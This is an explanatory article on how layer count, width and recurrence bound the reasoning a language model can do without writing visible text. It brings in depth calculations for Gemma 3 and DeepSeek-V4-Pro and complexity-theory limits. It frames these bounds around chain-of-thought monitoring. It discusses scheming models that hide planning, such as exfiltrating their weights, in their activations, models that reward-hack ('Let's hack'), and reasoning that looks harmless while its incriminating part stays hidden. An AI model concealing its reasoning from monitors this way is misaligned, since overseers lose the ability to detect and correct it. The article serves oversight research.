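# Layer count, width and recurrence as bounds on a language model's unwritten reasoning

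## What the bounds are meant to measure

A depth bound is a ceiling on how many computing steps a language model can carry out one after another before it must write something people can read. Researchers calculate it from the model's number of layers, its width (how many values it holds at one layer for one token), and whether it feeds internal results back into earlier layers. These bounds interest AI safety researchers because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read that text for signs of misbehaviour. A low bound is a reason to think that a model cannot carry out long reasoning without using that text.

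The misbehaviour of concern is scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned so that it can pursue other goals later. A scheming model would have to work out what its overseers want to see and when it could safely act otherwise. A depth bound is evidence about whether the model could do this without writing any of it down.

### How a transformer produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

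Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: at a given position it computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, and adds up what it finds there according to the weights. A feed-forward block then processes each position by itself. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two operations as

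$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

where $x_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ collects the vectors at positions 1 to $i$ after the layer below. The argument about depth hangs on those indices. Attention in layer $l$ takes in the results of layer $l-1$, at the same position or earlier ones, and nothing else.

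The plus signs mean that both parts add their output to a running sum and leave the rest of it in place. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets a late layer read what a much earlier layer added.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. The software running the model then samples one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts another forward pass on the longer sequence.

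Sampling a token discards a lot of information. One test case in Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, is a transformer with vectors of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. At 16 bits per number, a common precision, each vector holds 32,768 bits, while one token from that vocabulary carries a little over 17 bits.

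A chain of thought (CoT) is text that a model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write a lot of it, typically by rewarding only the final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes this as an opportunity for oversight. Because the reward is not applied directly to the reasoning, the CoT may contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. Models that exploit flaws in their tasks have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

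### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

About forty researchers signed that paper, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Depth bounds are an attempt to make its argument exact. The paper argues that the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights out of a company's servers, probably require sophisticated planning. Planning requires working memory to store intermediate results that later steps can build on.

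A transformer's activations can hold intermediate results for only a limited number of steps, because results move up through the layers and rightwards to later tokens, but never back down. A result can get from a late layer to an early one only through a sampled token. If a line of reasoning has more dependent steps than the layers can hold, the model must therefore write some of the intermediate results as text. The last premise is that people can understand this text by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words much as people do. Korbak and colleagues call the conclusion the externalized reasoning property.

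The grid below illustrates the middle of the argument with a three-layer transformer and a sequence of four tokens. In each label, the number stands for the token and the letter for the layer, so 3b is the result of layer 2 at token 3.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 1c | 2c | 3c | 4c |
| Layer 2 | 1b | 2b | 3b | 4b |
| Layer 1 | 1a | 2a | 3a | 4a |
| Embedding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

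Each cell depends only on cells in the row beneath it, in its own column or in columns to its left. Information about token 1 can therefore travel from its embedding to 2a, then to 3b, then to 4c, and influence the prediction of the fifth token. This route moves up one row and to the right at each step, and none of it is visible in the text.

Nothing the model computes at 2c can reach 3a directly, because 3a depends only on the embeddings of tokens 1, 2 and 3. Cell 2c feeds no other cell in the grid, only the prediction of the next token. If the model is writing the text, the software samples token 3 from that prediction, and the embedding of token 3 carries the result into 3a, in the bottom row. If token 3 was already part of the user's prompt, the prediction is not used, so 2c cannot affect 3a.

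Both situations have twelve cells, but the longest chain of cells that depend on one another differs. With all four tokens in the prompt, the chain has three links. With only token 1 in the prompt and the rest coming from the model, a chain can run up the first column, out through token 2, up the second column and so on, for twelve links, and a reader sees a token after every third link. Adding columns lengthens the visible chain but hardly lengthens the hidden stretches, which stay at three layers each however long the text becomes. Attention over a longer text adds a few elementary operations per layer, and this number grows only logarithmically.

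All this holds for the standard transformer. Designs with latent recurrence feed activations back into earlier computation without turning them into text, which reopens the route from 2c to 3a.

Even for the standard design, the grid shows only that some of the information used in a long computation passes through the text, and Korbak and colleagues claim no more than that. The written part of the reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations. A model could also, in principle, use words in a private sense that nobody can decode. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, though they think harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection probably do.

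They also separate two reasons why a model might reason aloud. It may be unable to do the task otherwise, which they call necessity, or it may just tend to, which they call propensity. They do not know how much each has contributed to the success of CoT monitoring so far. Depth bounds bear only on necessity, and propensity can disappear, for instance if a model learns that someone is reading its reasoning or if training penalises long reasoning.

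### Four quantities

When people ask how much unwritten reasoning a model can do, they tend to conflate four quantities: the total computation it does, the serial computation its architecture permits, the serial computation it actually performs, and the difficulty of the problems it can solve without writing out its reasoning.

Total computation is the number of operations, whatever their order. In the grid, it is twelve cells, with or without sampling. Developers can raise it greatly by widening the vectors or running longer inputs, and almost all of the extra work can be done in parallel.

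Permitted serial computation is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this length as the time the whole calculation would take with one processor for every elementary operation. An architecture caps it, and their measure, opaque serial depth, is roughly the cap on the part of the chain between one readable point and the next. Anyone who knows the design can put an upper bound on opaque serial depth before training starts.

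A model may perform much less serial computation on a given question than the bound allows. The residual stream lets information skip layers, so a prediction draws on short routes as well as long ones. Ferrando and colleagues analyze a simplified model with two attention layers, whose output is a sum over four routes. One passes through neither layer, two pass through a single layer, and one passes through both. Elhage and colleagues find that the direct connection from embedding to prediction often seems to help with common word pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". A 96-layer model has little need of its full depth to predict such pairs.

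The last quantity is the difficulty of the problems a model can solve without writing anything down. This is the quantity that matters for concerns about hidden planning. An overseer wants to know whether a model could devise a workable deception in its activations, and the number of sequential operations matters only as evidence about that. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that measuring what models can do without readable steps is in some sense closer to the property they care about.

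They prefer depth as the main measure for practical reasons. There is no standard way to elicit a model's full ability without a CoT. A model told to answer at once may perform below its ability, and fine-tuning heavy enough to correct this may teach it new skills. Nobody can know the result of such a test before training, whereas depth follows from the architecture, training recipe and planned deployment. They call their version of depth a "good (albeit imperfect) proxy" for the unwritten serial reasoning a model can do.

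Developers already argue in terms of this proxy. After people raised concerns about the architecture of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, the company's chief scientist stated that the depth of its computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is useful information about how much serial computation the architecture permits, but it does not establish how hard a problem Astra can solve without writing out its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's CoT is substantially less monitorable than that of OpenAI's earlier models, for reasons that remain unclear. They add that those earlier models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so the statement would still be true if Astra were two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

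Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind that paper, wants such disclosures to become routine. It proposes that companies publish a policy on which architectures could allow much more latent reasoning, with opaque serial depth as the baseline measure. The policy would also cover what evidence would convince the company that a deeper design does not make a model harder to monitor.

### Two kinds of looseness

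Two gaps separate the permitted serial computation from the difficulty of what a model can do unseen, and they pull in opposite directions.

One gap between a depth bound and a model's actual reasoning is unused depth. Training rewards correct predictions, not long chains of reasoning, so a model may learn short chains and leave much of the permitted depth unused. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note among their limitations that practice is often highly inefficient compared with the theoretical optimum. To the extent that this holds, a depth bound overstates how much hidden serial reasoning takes place. For an overseer, overestimating is the safer error, but further training might lead the model to use more of its depth, and the bound would not reflect the change.

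The other gap appears when a short serial computation replaces many steps of human reasoning. Someone adding up a thousand numbers by hand makes 999 additions in a row. A machine with enough adders can add the numbers in pairs, all at once, then do the same with the results, and finish in ten rounds. It still makes 999 additions, but the serial chain is about a hundred times shorter. Retrieval can shorten a chain even more. A person who wants the cube of 17 multiplies twice, while a model that met the answer in training may recall 4,913. In the extreme case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, an exponentially large lookup table can reproduce any function with little depth, so they must limit the size of the circuits they consider to exclude such tables.

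Developers can also push a model in this direction on purpose. Sheffield and colleagues discuss work that trains a model to compute several steps of its CoT inside a single forward pass, so that it no longer writes those steps out. Under their definition, the model's depth stays the same, because it has the same layers and still communicates through ordinary tokens.

None of these cases violates the bound, which limits how many operations can depend on one another in sequence between readable points. Ten rounds of parallel addition still count as ten steps. These cases do, though, weaken the inference that a model limited to few sequential steps can solve only easy problems. How much they weaken it depends on the task. Sums divide easily into parallel parts, and it is much less clear that plans do. Sheffield and colleagues argue that a model could consider many strategies in parallel but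 might still have to develop one of them by repeated revision. Which tasks require written reasoning can also change while the architecture stays fixed. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require it as models become capable of more complex reasoning in their activations.

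## How serial depth is calculated from an architecture

The simplest measure of how much serial computation an architecture permits is its number of layers. This works well for comparing two models of the same design, but there is no agreed definition of a layer. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers contains an attention step and a feed-forward step, so the count could equally be 192. In *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) count the two steps separately when they track signals through a network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalisation step, which rescales a vector to a standard size, should count as a separate layer, and whether an attention layer is deeper than a plain matrix multiplication. A new architecture may have parts unlike any of these, and a developer who wanted a low figure could choose whichever definition gave one.

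### Circuit depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by breaking the network down into elementary operations and counting those. They borrow the method from complexity theory, where researchers describe a calculation as a circuit: a diagram without loops, in which wires carry numbers and gates compute new numbers from the ones that reach them. Each wire carries one number. They permit two kinds of gate:

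- A gate may take two numbers and combine them by an associative operation, such as adding them, multiplying them or picking the larger.
- A gate may take one number and apply any function made of analytic (roughly, very smooth) pieces. Examples are the exponential, the square root and ReLU, a function common in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Every gate counts as one step. Moving numbers or reshaping a table of them is wiring and adds no steps. The depth of the circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output.

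Treating an exponential as a single step is a simplification, because a circuit of one-bit logic gates would need a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the same fixed precision everywhere, which makes this number of steps constant, and they leave it out. They note that an architecture whose numbers have many more bits than usual would need a different calculation.

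A network's depth is then

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{Length}(P)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the function that the network computes with its weights $\theta$, $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute this function, and $P$ ranges over the paths in each circuit. The size of $C$ may grow only polynomially with the number of weights, which rules out giant lookup tables.

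The definition uses a maximum because a calculation cannot finish before its longest chain of steps does. It also takes a minimum because the same function can be calculated in many ways, and a program with a needlessly long chain should not make a network count as deep. A sum therefore has the same depth whether the program adds its terms in pairs or one after another.

Finding the minimum circuit depth for a large network is probably intractable, but an upper bound is easy to find because the minimum cannot exceed the depth of any circuit that computes the same function. The program that runs the network describes such a circuit once every operation with many inputs is split into two-input gates. An ordinary transformer's sampled tokens count as readable, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass at the longest context.

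A published depth is an upper bound, so it can be too high but not too low, provided the calculation is correct. If someone finds a shallower circuit, the figure falls although the model has not changed. Low figures are therefore more informative than high ones, which may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough for a shallower circuit.

### A small network worked through

Most of the depth in real networks comes from sums, because every entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. With two-input gates, adding $n$ terms takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds (the brackets mean rounding up), since each round halves the number of terms. For example, a sum of 1,152 terms takes 11 rounds. No arrangement can do better, because after $k$ rounds a number can depend on at most $2^k$ inputs.

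Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the serial depth calculation with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four values each, and one output. Each hidden value is the ReLU of a weighted sum of the previous layer's values.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
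| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

The first hidden layer needs no addition because there is only one input. Each value in the second hidden layer needs four products, which the circuit computes at the same time, and then two rounds of addition.

Widening the hidden layers increases the depth far less than the number of multiplications. With 1,024 values in each layer instead of four, each of the two sums takes ten rounds instead of two, so the depth rises from 9 to 25. The number of multiplications rises from 24 to more than a million.

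The example also shows how loose an upper bound can be. The network adds no constants, so once its weights are fixed, it multiplies positive inputs by one number and negative inputs by another. The gate rules allow this function as one step because it takes a single number and has two smooth pieces. Under a literal reading of the definition, the network therefore has a depth of 1, and 9 is only the depth of the obvious circuit. A language model takes in far too many numbers for a single gate to replace it, but the published depths of language models are upper bounds of the same kind.

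### Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated the serial depths of four models from Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, work through the code, then verified the result themselves.

The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, has 26 layers and represents each token with 1,152 numbers. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens. The other four attend to the whole context, which can be up to 32,768 tokens long. One of the short-range layers breaks down as follows.

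| Part of the layer | Steps |
|---|---|
| Four normalisations of 17 steps each | 68 |
| Attention | 71 |
| Feed-forward block | 28 |
| Two additions to the residual stream | 2 |
| Total | 169 |

A normalisation takes 17 steps because it squares the 1,152 entries in one step, adds up the squares in 11 rounds, and uses five more steps to turn the sum into a scaling factor and apply it.

Attention gets its weights by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at every position in view. Of its 71 steps, 12 compute the queries and keys, 14 normalise them, and 3 add position information and a scaling factor. Another 9 compare a query with a key, 11 turn the scores into weights, and 10 add up the weighted information. The final 12 perform a matrix multiplication.

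Only two of these operations depend on the length of the context, and both depend on its logarithm. In a layer that attends to $T$ tokens, the total is $151 + 2\log_2 T$, which comes to 181 at 32,768 tokens. The whole model therefore has

$$22 \times 169 + 4 \times 181 + 48 = 4{,}490$$

steps. The last 48 are for looking up the embedding, a final normalisation and the conversion of the last vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. With the context length left open, the formula is $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$, so doubling the context adds eight steps.

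The larger models follow the same pattern. The calculator column gives the results of a program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote to automate the calculation.

| Model | Layers | Formula | By hand, full context | Steps per layer | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 | 173 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6{,}036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 | 183 | 7,958 |
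| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8{,}482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 | 182 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 | 188 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest and 2.6 times the depth. Steps per layer vary by less than a tenth within this family, so counting steps adds little to counting layers. Counting steps is more useful when comparing models with different designs.

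The calculator works on networks written in JAX, a Google library for numerical computing that can translate a program into a list of basic operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assigned a depth to each of about 75 such operations, and the calculator searches for the longest path through them. It runs in a few seconds, while someone calculating by hand can take several hours and may overlook details of the architecture.

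The calculator's figures are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, because it counts the steps in the code as written and misses shortcuts. Suppose a network multiplies six numbers by weights, adds up the products and then adds a constant. The code as written takes one step for the products, three for the sum and one for the constant. But three rounds of addition can handle eight terms, so the constant can join the sum without an extra step. The overestimate is nearly the same for all four models, between 27% and 29%, so comparisons between two calculator results are more reliable than the results themselves.

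### Redwood's convention

Sheffield and colleagues use the same overall definition with different gates. Each of their gates can compute any function that takes two 32-bit values and returns one 32-bit value. They also replace the polynomial size limit with a fixed limit of $10^{26}$ gates, because a polynomial limit is meaningful only for a family of networks of increasing size and they want a definition that applies to a single model. They estimate that $10^{26}$ gates is about a million times more than current frontier models need.

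The circuit can also differ from the network in ways that barely affect the output, such as the order in which it adds numbers or how it rounds them. But it cannot be a different model that performs equally well. Training a shallower network to match a deep network's benchmark scores would not lower the deep network's serial depth.

They call the result NLS depth, short for "Natural-Language-rooted node-Separated depth", after their rule for which outputs count as readable. For Gemma 3 1B, they calculate an upper bound of 1,954, less than half the 4,490 figure. Three kinds of reduction account for most of the difference.

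Packing activations together reduces the serial depth. Gemma's activations have 16 bits, so two fit on one 32-bit wire and a single gate can combine four, which often saves a round of addition. The circuit can also fuse operations. Because the weights are constants, one gate can multiply two activations by their weights, add the products and apply a ReLU, which would take three steps under the rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Finally, the circuit can compute a normalisation's scaling factor during the next matrix multiplication and apply it afterwards. Running most of the normalisation in parallel this way removes many steps, because normalisation takes up 68 of the 169 steps in the earlier count of a short-range layer, even without the normalisation inside attention.

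With these savings, a short-range layer takes 73 steps and a layer with full attention 79. Converting the last vector into a token takes 32, including the search for the highest-scoring token, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not count:

$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954$$

Sheffield and colleagues also give an approximation for standard transformers in which every layer attends to the whole context:

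$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width and $S$ the length of the context in tokens. The logarithms come from the sums in each layer. Three sums run over the width, one over the context, and one over the inside of the feed-forward block. That block is usually four times as wide as the rest of the model, so its sum contributes another $\lceil\log_2 d\rceil$ plus 2. Of the remaining 15 steps, 7 are for comparing queries with keys of a typical size, and 8 are for everything else. For Gemma 3 1B, the approximation gives 1,976, close to the detailed count.

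Now take a hypothetical model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (which is $2^{13}$) and a context of about a million tokens ($2^{20}$). Each layer takes $4 \times 13 + 20 + 17 = 89$ steps, and the model has an NLS depth of

$$60 \times 89 = 5{,}340$$

Doubling the context adds one step per layer, or 60 steps in total (about 1%). Doubling the width adds four steps per layer, or 240 in total (4.5%), but roughly quadruples the number of weights. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. In practice the context matters even less, because many current models use sparse attention, which covers only part of a long context.

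### What the figures can be compared with

An absolute depth means little by itself because it depends on how it is calculated. Gemma 3 1B can have a depth of 4,490 or 1,954. Applying the formula for Gemma's layers to the hypothetical 60-layer model gives a depth of about 12,300 instead of 5,340.

The ratio between two models' depths varies much less between methods than the counts themselves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method gives a count about 2.3 times Redwood's for both models, so under either method the 60-layer model is about 2.7 times as deep as Gemma 3 1B. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that developers who keep their architecture secret report its depth as a multiple of the depth of a publicly known model. The developer should calculate both depths under the same rules and put similar effort into finding shortcuts for each. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 is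 a ratio, but GPT-4's architecture is not public either, so outsiders cannot convert the ratio into a number of steps.

A gate step is also not a step of reasoning. In Gemma 3 1B, adding up the products for one entry of a matrix multiplication takes 11 steps, and two-fifths of the steps in a short-range layer only rescale vectors. A person might write "the test is on Friday, so I should wait until Saturday" as one step of an argument, but no fixed number of gates corresponds to a step like that. A depth of 4,490 therefore does not mean that the model can chain together 4,490 inferences before it writes a token. The number could be far lower, and it can't be determined from the gate count.

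### Whether experts make a model shallower

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used their calculator to examine mixture-of-experts models. Each layer in these models contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token, so the model can have many more weights than it uses at any one time. Ordinary models, called dense models, use all their weights for every token.

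The researchers built a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion weights, of which about 11 billion are active for each token. The calculator gives it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model with a similar number of active weights. They infer that a mixture-of-experts design likely reduces depth.

But the models differ in several other ways, which could explain the gap just as well.

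| | Mixture-of-experts model | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 48 |
| Tokens of context | 512 | 128,000 |
| Width | 2,048 | 3,840 |
| Depth from the calculator | 4,096 | 11,268 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no dense model of the same shape, but their formula for Gemma's layers allows a rough comparison. With 512 tokens of context, a layer of Gemma 3 12B takes 177 steps. A version with only 28 such layers would have a depth, calculated by hand, of $28 \times 177 + 50 = 5{,}006$, including 50 steps for the operations before the first layer and after the last. The calculator overestimates the depth of Gemma 3 12B by 29%, so it would give about 6,400 for this shortened version. Cutting the layers and the context thus accounts for about two-thirds of the gap before any experts are added.

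The rest of the gap may have little to do with experts either. The mixture-of-experts model is narrower, which shortens its sums slightly. Gemma's layers also normalise more than most, after each block as well as before it, and on the queries and keys. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their test model "vanilla" and do not say whether it has these extra steps. If it has none of them, a dense model with the test model's layer count, width and context, and otherwise typical proportions, would have a depth of about 3,400 when calculated by hand. The calculator would give about 4,400, less than a tenth above the 4,096 for the model with experts.

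So the comparison is weak evidence that experts themselves make a model shallower. They run in parallel, and combining the results of eight of them takes only a few steps. But they let a developer add weights without adding layers. A developer who does this will end up with a shallower model than one who stacks more layers, and in that sense Brown-Cohen and colleagues may well be right.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and cheap serial loops

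The opposite problem occurs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 61 layers and 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Its NLS depth is unusually high for its design. Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to an operation that involves hardly any computation, and they regard the result as a flaw in their definition.

The operation belongs to DeepSeek's version of the residual stream, which consists of several parallel streams that the model mixes as it goes. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the update as

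$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

where $X_l$ contains the parallel streams and $F_l$ is an attention or expert block. $A_l$ combines the streams into one input for the block, $C_l$ distributes the block's output over the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the existing streams with one another. Xie and colleagues, who introduced this version of the design, use four streams as their typical case, which makes $B_l$ a table of 16 numbers.

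Unrestricted mixing can amplify signals as they pass through many layers. Xie and colleagues measured amplification of up to about 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion weights. To prevent this, DeepSeek's method forces every row and every column of $B_l$ to sum to 1. It uses the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which divides each column by its sum and then each row by its sum. Dividing the rows slightly changes the column sums, so the model repeats both steps 20 times.

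Each repetition needs the result of the one before, so they form a serial chain. Sheffield and colleagues count 100 steps for the 20 repetitions. The model does this twice in every layer, once for attention and once for the experts, which gives

$$100 \times 2 \times 61 = 12{,}200$$

steps. They call this the dominant term in their calculation. Yet they also state that without these loops the longest remaining path is only 25% shorter, and that no open model that reasons in a CoT has an NLS depth above 17,000.

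These figures are inconsistent if the 12,200 steps are simply subtracted from the total. Subtracting them from a total of at most 17,000 would leave at most 4,800 steps and shorten the path by at least 72%. For the subtraction to shorten the path by only 25%, the total would have to be 48,800.

DeepSeek's equation suggests an explanation. The loops are needed only for $B_l$, which the model can compute at the same time as the output of the block $F_l$. Because these two branches run in parallel, the depth depends on the longer one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the branch with the loop takes 120 steps and the branch through the block takes 90. The longest path is then 120 steps. Removing the loop's 100 steps shortens the longest path by only 25%, to 90 steps, because the branch through the block is still there. With the loops included, these figures would give a total of 14,640 steps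 over the model's 122 blocks, which is below the ceiling of 17,000.

The three published figures can therefore all be correct, but they leave a difference unexplained. If the total is between 12,200 and 17,000 steps, the path without the loops has between 9,150 and 12,750, or 150 to 209 per layer, compared with 89 per layer in the hypothetical 60-layer transformer. The difference may come from DeepSeek's attention, which is more complicated than the standard kind because some of its layers compress the information from earlier tokens and then select which parts to use. Sheffield and colleagues do not break down the path without the loops, so this explanation cannot be checked.

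If the 25% is right, the loops inflate the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by about a third, much less than a reader might infer from the figure of 12,200. This is still a distortion, because the loops cannot contribute much to hidden reasoning. Each starts from only 16 numbers and contains no learned weights, so training cannot shape what it does with them. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek could avoid the loops with little or no loss of performance. They cite *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026), subtitled "You Don't Need 20 Sinkhorn-Knopp Iterations", but have not reviewed it in depth.

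They consider two ways to repair the measure. One is to allow larger gates. A gate with two 256-bit inputs could take in all 16 numbers at once, reducing the whole loop to a single step. But the weights could then no longer be constants built into the circuit. Otherwise, a single gate could replace any learned part of the network with few enough inputs and outputs, much as one gate can replace the small network with a depth of 9. The other repair is to count serial paths less when they involve little computation. This is closer to what an overseer cares about, but nobody has worked out how to do it.

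Until then, someone has to judge such cases individually. DeepSeek's loops are easy to judge, and a company could justify leaving them out by disclosing only how much computation and how many learned weights they involve. Kimi-K3, another open model with unusually high depth, is harder to judge because its extra steps come from a recurrent form of attention that does have learned weights.

### How depth grows with scale

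For ordinary transformers, depth grows much more slowly than size. Sheffield and colleagues compared the open models whose NLS depth they had calculated and found that depth was roughly proportional to the fourth root of the number of active weights (the fitted exponent is 0.26). A model with 16 times as many active weights would be about twice as deep. The Gemma 3 family fits this fairly well, with an exponent of about 0.29 from the 1B to the 27B model.

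They combine this with two other estimates to predict growth over time. According to the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to get the best model from a given amount of training compute, the number of active weights should grow with the square root of that compute. Depth would then grow with its eighth root. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold per year. This gives an annual growth in depth of

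$$5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$$

or a doubling every three to four years.

Each step in this calculation could be wrong. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that the best designs will increase depth somewhat faster, though with an exponent as small as one-eighth, depth could grow faster than estimated and still grow slowly. Depth would grow more slowly if developers put more of their compute into longer training and less into active weights. Among the open models that Sheffield and colleagues plot, depth has not increased significantly in recent years, apart from very recent exceptions such as Kimi-K3. Developers have increased serial computation mainly by letting models write longer chains of thought, which adds no opaque depth.

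The ceiling of 17,000 applies only to open models, because the developers of closed models do not publish their architectures. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth.

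## What a fixed number of layers can and cannot compute

A depth of 5,340 gate steps limits how long a chain of dependent operations can be, but it does not show which problems fit within that limit. Complexity theorists study the related question of how much computation a problem needs as its input grows. Because a transformer has the same number of layers whether its input has ten tokens or a million, the question for transformers is which problems a circuit can solve at every input length without getting deeper.

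### TC0, NC1 and P

The answer uses three classes of problem.

- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Every step may depend on the one before.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when each gate has at most two inputs. The number of gates may grow polynomially, but the depth may grow only in proportion to $\log n$.
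- TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that does not grow at all. The number of gates may again grow polynomially. In exchange for the fixed depth, a gate may take any number of inputs and report whether most of them are 1.

A circuit of fixed depth can count if it has majority gates, so it can also add $n$ numbers or multiply two long numbers. With two-input gates, the depth needed to add $n$ numbers grows with $\log n$.

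A tree of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can replace a majority gate, so NC1 contains everything in TC0. P contains everything in NC1, provided the circuits are uniform, meaning that one simple program generates them for all input lengths. Most theorists believe the three classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

The standard test case for TC0 and NC1 is to decide whether carrying out a list of $n$ rearrangements of five cards, in order, returns the cards to where they started. This problem is in NC1, and David Barrington showed in 1986 that no problem in NC1 is harder. So if TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NC1.

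### The limit on a single forward pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC0. Limited precision means that each value inside the model has a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length. A vector can then point to any position in the input, but it can't hold all of a long input for a single feed-forward block to process.

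The proof converts the transformer into a circuit piece by piece. Attention is a weighted sum over positions, which majority gates can compute in a fixed depth, and the feed-forward blocks work on few enough bits that a fixed-depth circuit can compute them too. Stacking a fixed number of layers therefore still gives a circuit of fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to each layer processing all positions at once, which is also what makes transformers fast to train. They suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

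Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, point out that such proofs round a sum once, at the end, while real hardware rounds after every addition. They proved that the TC0 limit also holds with this kind of rounding for fixed-point numbers, but left the question open for floating-point numbers whose precision and exponents both grow with $\log n$. If the number of bits per value stays fixed while the input grows, the limit is tighter, and the model cannot tell whether a long enough string contains an even number of 1s.

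Membership in TC0 is a theorem. To conclude that a transformer cannot solve a particular problem, one usually has to add a conjecture.

| Problem | Out of reach for a fixed number of layers if |
|---|---|
| Tracking $n$ shuffles of five cards | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network | TC0 ≠ L (problems solvable with memory proportional to $\log n$) |
| Working out the output of a given circuit | TC0 ≠ P |
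| Deciding whether a logical formula can be true | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Planning a sequence of actions, in a classic AI formalism | No conjecture needed |

The planning problem in the last row is outside Merrill and Sabharwal's version of TC0, and proving this requires no conjecture. Every problem in that class can be solved with logarithmic memory. The planning problem is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and theorists have proved that logarithmic memory isn't enough for all of those. But this kind of planning is probably too hard for P as well. If so, a model that wrote out a reasonable amount of reasoning would also fail on the worst cases, so the result does little to distinguish what hidden and written reasoning can solve.

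### What written steps add

Writing out intermediate steps does help with problems in P. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit of $T$ gates if it first writes about $T$ tokens.

The construction orders the circuit's gates so that each comes after its inputs. The model then writes one token per gate, a 0 or a 1. The vector that marks each position also stores the type of the next gate and the addresses of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values from the text, a feed-forward block computes the result, and the next token records it. That token enters the network at the first layer, so the model can use every layer again for the next gate. With polynomially many tokens, the construction can solve every problem in P. It uses different weights for each input length, so it doesn't provide one model that works at every length.

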